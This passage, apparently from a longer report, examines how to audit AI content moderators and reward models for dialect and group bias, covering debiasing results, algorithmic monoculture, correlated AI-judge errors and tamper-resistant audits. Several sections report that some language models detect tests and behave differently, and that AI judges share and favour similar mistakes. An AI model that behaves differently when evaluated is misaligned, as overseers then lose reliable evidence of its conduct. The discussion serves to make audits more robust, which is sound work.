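| 100% | Ordinary | 95.0% | 68.2% | 11.5 points |
| 99.5% | Ordinary | 97.7% | 84.6% | 5.2 points |
| 99.5% | Balanced sampling | 98.7% | 90.8% | 3.0 points |
| 99.5% | Worst-group | 98.7% | 91.5% | 2.9 points |
| 99% | Ordinary | 99.95% | 99.5% | 0.1 points |
| One-sixth | Ordinary, on balanced data | 100.0% | 99.95% | 0.0 points |

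Kim and colleagues attribute the worst-group method's improvement to balanced exposure to the dialects, because balanced sampling alone achieved 2.24 of the 2.31 points. But the gap varied from run to run with standard deviations of about 6 points, so ten runs are too few to reliably distinguish any of the three methods at 99.5%.

In the 99% row, ordinary training without balancing almost eliminated the gap when 1% of the training prompts (about 42, or eight per dialect) were in dialect. Exposure to dialect seems to matter far more than balance, at least on this task.

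The filter passes the strict test after retraining on balanced data. Its lowest accuracy across the 12 combinations of variety and harmfulness was 99.95%, so its average miss rate was at most 0.05% in every variety, including those it over-flagged before retraining.

However, the task was probably too easy. The harmless prompts came from captions of everyday photographs and the harmful ones from a collection of risky prompts, so the model may have learned to recognise the source. GPT-5.4 also wrote the dialect in both the training and test prompts. Real posts are much harder to sort, and a few dozen examples are unlikely to be enough.

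*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), an older study of tweets, found that methods that adjusted the training of a toxicity classifier mostly failed to remove its dialect bias. The researchers also had GPT-3 translate tweets from African American English into a variety closer to white users' English, and used the translations to relabel some tweets as harmless. Training on the new labels cut false flags on African American English more than any other method they tested.

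It also lowered the classifier's F1 score by one point. F1 combines misses with false flags, so the drop doesn't show whether the classifier missed more abuse. It may have missed more, because the researchers agreed with only 84% of the relabelling decisions, and some of the rest may have marked real abuse as harmless. But if the test labels had the same bias as the old training labels, part of the drop may come from correct predictions that were counted as errors.

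### Repairing a reward model

Li and colleagues measured how well reward models agreed with different groups of raters, then tried to repair two of the models. Their method, FaRM, uses pairs of answers to the same controversial question, each written from a different group's perspective. It retrains the reward model to score the two answers alike, with a penalty for moving its weights too far from their original values. Without that penalty, the best solution would be to give every answer the same score, which would make the model useless for training a chatbot.

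The table shows results for the larger model, which has 3 billion parameters. The last four rows are scores out of 100 on a standard test of how well a reward model picks the better of two answers.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap in agreement between groups | 5.5 points | 3.1 points |
| Chat | 91.6 | 81.8 |
| Difficult chat | 84.9 | 73.9 |
| Safety | 92.7 | 87.5 |
| Reasoning | 94.5 | 86.1 |

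The repaired model gets 12.5% of the safety comparisons wrong, up from 7.3%, so a chatbot trained on its scores would more often learn to prefer the unsafe answer, whoever asked the question. Li and colleagues call this a slight compromise, but the repaired model is not "equally effective" by any reasonable definition. They also report that the repair improved the model's agreement with the groups it had matched worst and could slightly reduce its agreement with some it had matched well.

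The loss follows from FaRM's method, which penalises the differences in score that make a reward model useful, even when one answer is better than another.

*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* avoids this by adding a fairness constraint while the reward model is learning from people's choices. One version requires the model's average confidence in the answer people preferred to be about equal across groups. With this constraint, the bias score of Google's Gemma 2 2B on ambiguous questions from BBQ, the stereotyping test, fell from 14.7 to 6.8. Its accuracy on those questions fell from 63.9% to 63.2%, and its accuracy on clear questions rose from 83.2% to 83.9%.

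That is a much better trade-off than FaRM's, but the comparison is with the original language model, not with an ordinary reward model trained on the same preferences, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the constraint. BBQ also doesn't test whether the reward model still ranks a safe answer above a dangerous one, which FaRM got worse at.

### Who pays for the search

Under the 1991 Act, the plaintiff has to prove that an alternative exists. Black and colleagues propose that the developer should have to show, as part of proving necessity, that it made a reasonable search for one before launching the model. They reason that a model isn't "necessary" if an equally good one with a smaller gap was available, and that developers already compare many versions to find the most accurate. Their proposal has some legal support. The Uniform Guidelines make a search for alternatives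 part of validating a test, and an appeals court took a similar view of the employer's burden in 2006.

The main example is Upstart, an online lender that agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model. The monitor found lower approval rates for Black applicants, then tried different combinations of inputs and settings. It found several alternatives with smaller gaps whose performance fell within the original model's margin of error. The work took almost two years, and Upstart changed its model before the monitor could recommend a replacement. The company also rejected the monitor's approach, saying it would "unacceptably compromise" accuracy. The case supports the claim that alternatives exist, but also shows how easily a company can dispute whether one is accurate enough.

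A developer who retrains a model to narrow a gap would need to know when to stop. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes retraining as long as the expected reduction in the gap is worth more than the cost of another model. Its method gives an upper limit on the expected reduction that holds with high probability, so a company could show a court that further retraining was unlikely to help. On public credit and housing datasets, the gain from each extra model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and sometimes after fewer than ten.

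This rule answers the complaint that a search could go on forever, but a developer could abuse it. The developer decides how much a smaller gap is worth, and could set that value near zero and stop after the first model. An auditor or regulator should set the value instead. The guarantee also covers only repetitions of the same training process. If annotators have misread a dialect, all 60 models will learn from the same wrong labels, and the money would be better spent on new labels.

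Black and colleagues expect searches to be cheap partly because lenders and employers tend to use fairly simple models. Almost any company can afford to retrain DistilBERT 60 times, but retraining a large guard model that often could be expensive. A small website that rents its moderator can't retrain it, so only the vendor could do the search. When nobody does it, this harms the people whose harmless posts are removed and those who read the abuse that stays up.

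## What group comparisons miss when the overseer is an AI

Suppose five platforms each ban 5% of their users by mistake, in both group A and group B. Every impact ratio is 1, so an audit of each platform finds no gap. But the ratios don't show whether the platforms are banning the same people. Consider ten million people who use all five platforms. If the platforms' mistakes are independent, the chance that all five wrongly ban the same person is 0.05^5, so about 3 people would be shut out of every platform. If all five use one moderator with one threshold, and people post the same things everywhere, the chance is 5%, so 500,000 people would be shut out.

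The essay *algorithmic fairness category error* criticizes the dominance of group comparisons in work on algorithmic fairness and argues that "bias audits" have turned them into a ritual. An AI overseer can do well in such a comparison and still fail people. It may make the same mistake about a person on one site after another, or the AI that checks its work may make the same mistakes. The overseer may also behave differently during a test than in normal use, or make decisions that nobody at the company can explain.

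### One moderator on many platforms

A shared moderator doesn't make more mistakes in total. If errors were independent, about 23% of people would lose at least one account. Under the shared moderator, only 5% would, but they would lose all five. Sharing is therefore worse if losing all five accounts does more than five times the harm of losing one, which seems likely because someone banned from one platform can usually go to another.

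*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring this by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. A result of 1 means failures are no more concentrated than they would be by chance. For the shared moderator, the result is 0.05 divided by 0.05^5, or 160,000.

They then trained models for three prediction tasks on US census data. The measure stayed near 1 for racial groups but was consistently higher for individuals, so an auditor who compared only racial groups would have seen little of the problem. Training the models on the same examples generally made them fail the same people more often. Adapting them from the same base model did not always have that effect. In a test of spotting earrings and necklaces in photographs, failures were less concentrated on the same people when the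 models were adapted from one large general model than when they were trained from scratch.

The best evidence from real decisions comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company whose online games screened more than 3 million applicants for 156 employers. Among people who applied for ten positions, the software recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than chance would produce. In a simulation, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

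For comparison, the researchers looked at an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 applications to 108 large firms. Applicants were rejected everywhere at almost exactly the rate that independent decisions would produce. The contrast probably exaggerates the effect of the software, because the experiment used fictitious applicants with similar qualifications. Real applicants differ in ability, and several independent managers might all reject a weak one.

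The pymetrics records also show how pooling can hide a gap between groups. Across all applications, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. But about 11% of individual positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants, even after correcting for multiple tests. An auditor of a company that supplies moderators to many platforms should likewise calculate the ratios separately for each platform.

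Buying moderators from different companies gives limited protection because language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The paper also simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been unrelated, though some of those rejected everywhere may have been poor candidates.

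A single shared blind spot is enough to cause this kind of exclusion. Suppose five moderators each wrongly ban 5% of users, and 1% of users have a habit, such as quoting violent song lyrics, that all five misread. At least 1% of users will then be wrongly banned by all five, over 30,000 times the rate if their mistakes were independent. If the habit is equally common in every recorded group, no group comparison will reveal the exclusion.

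Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that a shared algorithm need not shut more people out of work. Ninety firms with one vacancy each will hire ninety people whether or not they use the same ranking. Once the first firm has hired its top choice, the next firm can hire the applicant ranked second. They concede that this fails if every firm hires anyone who scores above a fixed threshold, but object that the number of jobs would then depend on the algorithms. A moderator does use a fixed threshold, and a platform has no set number of posts to allow, so their reply doesn't apply to shared moderation.

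They also say that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when one algorithm makes every decision, and this does apply to platforms. If five platforms share a moderator that misreads a dialect, fixing it once helps the dialect's speakers on all five.

But a shared model can't give an independent second opinion. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that when two firms each hire one person, a common ranking can be more accurate than either firm's own judgement and still lead to worse hires overall. This is because the second firm has to take the next name on the same list instead of making its own assessment. Platforms don't compete for posts in this way, so the theorem doesn't apply directly, but something similar happens on appeal. If a moderator wrongly banned 5% of users and they all appealed, a reviewer who repeated only 5% of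 those mistakes would leave 0.25% of users wrongly banned. If the same moderator decided the appeals, all 5% would stay banned.

To add a per-person check to the group comparison, an auditor can run the same sample of harmless posts through every platform's moderator and count the share that all the moderators remove, overall and by group. This doesn't require tracing anyone's accounts from site to site. The pymetrics researchers similarly ran applicants through all of the company's models and found that each applicant would have been recommended by at least one.

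If the share is high, platforms could choose at random among equally accurate models. Hedden and Raghavan report that the philosopher Kathleen Creel prefers this kind of remedy for hiring. Disparate impact law would not require it, because the law compares groups under one company's practice. Someone whom every platform bans for quoting song lyrics therefore has no claim under that law.

### When an AI judge supplies the correct answers

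Paying people to decide which of thousands of posts were harmless is expensive. It is cheaper to use an AI judge, a language model that grades the AI moderator's decisions. This works only if the judge and the moderator make different mistakes.

In the original log, the moderator wrongly removed 30 of group B's 960 harmless posts and missed 10 of its 40 rule-breaking posts. Suppose 25 of the 30 removed posts were jokes and greetings in B's dialect, and the 10 missed posts were insults in that dialect. If an AI judge labels the log and misreads the dialect in the same way, it would mark the 25 jokes and greetings as violations and the 10 insults as harmless.

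| | Group A | Group B, people's labels | Group B, AI judge's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal rate | 3% | 6% | 6% |
| False-flag rate | 0.6% | 30 of 960 (3.1%) | 5 of 945 (0.5%) |
| Miss rate | 7.7% | 10 of 40 (25%) | 0 of 55 (0%) |
| Share of removals that are correct | 80% | 50% | 92% |

Measured against the judge's labels, the moderator now appears to treat group B better than group A. Only the removal rate is still higher for group B, because it doesn't depend on labels. But the judge's labels seem to explain that gap too, since they raise B's apparent rate of rule-breaking from 4% to 5.5%.

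A judge whose mistakes were unrelated to the moderator's would distort the comparison much less. If it misread 25 of B's harmless posts at random, on average fewer than one would be among the 30 the moderator wrongly removed, and the gap in false-flag rates would remain.

The main studies of shared mistakes show that AI models often make the same ones, but they used exam questions and chatbot answers, so they can't show how often AI judges and moderators misread the same dialect. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine AI judges marked other models' written answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for those models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's,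 although on a multiple-choice version of the questions the small Qwen scored 41% and Llama 51%.

Across 130 models, the more capable ones made mistakes that were more alike, even when the models came from different developers. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that these are correlations. To prove that similarity causes the higher marks, someone would have to make a model less similar to its judge without making it worse.

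Using several judges helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth with the formula

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

where *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. (The correction for several posts by one author has the same form.) Their ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones.

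Better judges shared more of their mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 picked the better of two answers 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula, the three were worth only 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was still right 93% of the time, so an auditor has good reason to use them, but shouldn't treat a unanimous vote as three separate confirmations. Adding a different type of AI judge may not solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the errors of decision models, which are cheaper and faster, correlate with those of language models.

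Another approach is to have a second model read the first one's reasoning and then give its own verdict. *Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on factual questions with an added misleading cue, such as a claim that experts favoured a particular answer. Qwen2.5-72B alone answered 66.5% of these questions correctly. Accuracy was 74.0% when one Qwen model audited another and 82.8% when GPT-4o audited Qwen2.5-72B. The comparison between auditors isn't quite fair, because the all-Qwen pair started from a smaller and weaker model.

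The study also found that a model can resist a bias and still be bad at correcting it in other models. When the cue was a claim that most people had chosen a wrong answer, Kimi-K2.5 was right 87.5% of the time alone but only 40.0% when it audited Qwen's reasoning. When the cue was the user's own opinion, an audit by GPT-4o slightly lowered accuracy, while an audit by GLM-5 raised it from 65.5% to 89.0%. An auditor therefore can't assume that a model with a good general reputation will catch dialect bias, which these experiments didn't cover.

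People have to label some of the posts. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. For a dialect, its speakers would have to supply the labels. They would also need to label posts on which the judge and the moderator agree, because any misreading the two share will be among those posts. In the log, reading group B's 60 removed posts would take an hour or two and reveal all 25 misread jokes and greetings. The 10 missed insults are harder to find because they are scattered among 940 posts that the moderator left up.

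### Audits that a company or a model can recognise

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced emissions only during those tests. Vadlamani and colleagues cite the scandal as a warning about relying on pre-release tests. A platform could similarly recognize an auditor's account and send its traffic to a more careful model.

A moderator can also perform better in tests than in use without anyone intending it, as OpenAI's moderation service did on template phrases similar to its training data. AI developers and outside researchers have reported that some advanced language models can detect when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently as a result. Those reports mostly concern chatbots and agents, so it is unclear whether moderators do this too.

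Someone working for the company could also join an audit in which several organisations pool their results because each has only a few posts from a narrow set of users. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, simulated 20 honest auditors measuring how often a language model flagged comments about Christians and Muslims as toxic. The true gap was about 23 percentage points. Two dishonest auditors who submitted invented counts could shrink the measured gap enough for the model to pass as fair.

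Biswas and colleagues propose checking each auditor's reports against that auditor's own earlier ones, because discarding unusual reports would also exclude honest auditors with unusual users. In each round, auditors submit a limited number of results and give less weight to any auditor whose figures are inconsistent with its previous ones. An honest auditor keeps sampling from the same posts, so its figures stay fairly steady, while a dishonest one has to keep adjusting its figures to cancel out the real gap. With this defence, very unfair and moderately unfair models never passed, even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest. The defence worked less well for models close to the pass mark.

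The method works only if the platform can't distinguish an auditor's posts from ordinary ones, so it can't catch a platform that detects audits and behaves differently during them, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. Unless the auditors have correct labels for their posts, it also measures only the gap in flag rates.

Smaller audits are easier to repeat and may attract less attention. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that reduces the number of posts an auditor has to submit. The method trains two imitations of the moderator that both fit all the scores seen so far, one with the largest possible gap between groups and one with the smallest. It then submits the posts on which the two disagree most. On a hate speech detector that the researchers had deliberately biased, the method needed 144 posts on average to estimate the gap to within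 0.02, compared with 5,956 for ordinary sampling balanced by group.

This saves queries but little labelling, since the method draws on a large pool of posts already labelled for toxicity and group. In the published tests, it also measures a gap in ranking, which is how often a harmful post scores above a harmless one. A moderator can rank posts equally well in two dialects and still treat their speakers differently, because the threshold falls in a different place relative to each dialect's scores. NSFW-T, the image-prompt filter, would have passed an audit that measured only ranking. Its *d′* values imply that it ranks prompts correctly about 87% of the time in standard English and 88% in African American English, yet it blocks about twice as many harmless prompts in African American English.

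The simplest protection against a moderator that behaves differently when audited is to audit decisions it has already made. If an auditor samples last month's posts from the log, the moderator judged them before the sample was drawn, so it could not have singled them out for different treatment.

A company could edit the log before handing it over, but the auditor can check it against removal notices that users have kept. Suppose the company deletes 1% of removals from the log, and volunteers send the auditor 500 notices chosen without the company's knowledge. The chance that all 500 removals are still in the log is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. The check works less well if the company mostly deletes records of removals that affected people unlikely to volunteer, so the auditor should seek notices from every group.

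### Reasons, updates and appeals

Duke Power lost partly because its reason for adopting its tests was so weak. The necessity step works only if someone can give a reason that a court can examine. The company that runs an AI moderator is still responsible for it, but its staff may not know why the model removed a particular post.

Chance and Chang note that current moderation systems receive their rules as ordinary text, such as definitions and category boundaries, which the model has to interpret. The operator can therefore give a court the written policy to read, which looks like an improvement on older classifiers that learned only from labels.

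But the model may not follow the policy closely. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* found that models cited only a small part of the policy they received, and that 95% to 96% of their decisions stayed the same when the instructions were made more or less detailed. This may be because most posts are easy to judge under any version, but the finding still means that a carefully worded exception is weak evidence that the moderator applies it.

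The company can also ask the model for its reasons, but a language model produces an explanation the same way it produces any other text, so the explanation may not describe what led to the decision. An auditor can test it. If the stated reason for removing a post is that it contains a threat, the auditor can have a speaker of the post's dialect rewrite it in standard English with the same meaning. If the rewritten post stays up, the stated reason was at best incomplete. A company that ran such tests on a sample of removals would have better evidence to offer in court than the model's own explanations.

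Even a good explanation can go out of date. New York's hiring law accepts an audit up to a year old, and a company may update its model many times a year. Vadlamani and colleagues want auditors to monitor systems continuously after release, because users, data and models change. Continuous monitoring means running many tests, so the auditor must set a stricter threshold for each one to avoid false alarms. The company should also keep a copy of every version it has used, so that someone whose post was removed in March can challenge the version that removed it.

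Even repeated audits don't explain a removal to the person whose post was taken down, or give them a way to contest it. The platform has to tell the author which rule the post broke and let someone other than the original moderator reconsider the decision. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give reasons for removals and to handle complaints, and doesn't let them decide complaints by automated means alone. Notice and appeal also help people whom group comparisons would miss, such as the users who quote song lyrics.

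Appeals can't replace the group comparison, because some groups may use them less. In the log, the moderator wrongly removed 60 of group A's posts and 30 of group B's. Suppose 40% of the affected authors in A appeal but only 10% in B, perhaps because the form is in standard English, and every appeal succeeds. The platform then restores 24 of A's posts and 3 of B's. The share of harmless posts that stay removed is 0.4% for A and 2.8% for B, so B's rate goes from about five times A's to more than seven times. An auditor should compare the groups both before and after appeals.

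Appeals also depend on people knowing that a decision was made. A pupil isn't told when the monitor doesn't flag their message, and a user isn't told when a chatbot answers badly because of a reward model's scores. Auditors have to look for these errors by sampling unflagged messages and testing the finished chatbot, because they can't rely on complaints as they can for removed posts.

### Whether human overseers would do better

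People have versions of all these faults. Annotators who don't know a dialect tend to misread it in the same direction, officials behave better when an inspector is watching, and a manager's stated reason for rejecting someone may not be the real one. Human decisions are also harder to test, because a moderator who is shown last month's post again with one word changed may remember the original. An auditor can run a saved copy of a model on a thousand such pairs in an afternoon.

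The testing advantage depends on the company saving old versions and letting auditors use them. An outsider who can only send posts to a live service, and can't tell which version is running, loses much of this advantage.

Human decision-makers are probably less likely than a single AI model to all reject the same person. The 2022 paper by Bommasani and colleagues cites a study in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions. An applicant who faced prejudice at one firm therefore had a better chance at another. When one model screens for all the firms, the applicant gets the same judgement everywhere.

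Human disagreement is also useful to an auditor because it shows which cases need a closer look. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of posts on which Reddit's moderators disagreed, found that models had more trouble with these posts too. But when two models make the same mistake on a post, their agreement gives the auditor no sign that the post is doubtful.

Large platforms are unlikely to go back to human moderation. *The Gray Area* cites Meta's report that AI tools detect about 95% of the hate speech it removes from Facebook and Instagram before users report it. A platform with a limited number of human reviewers would get the most from them by having them decide appeals and label random samples for audits, since both tasks need someone who doesn't miss the same things the model does.
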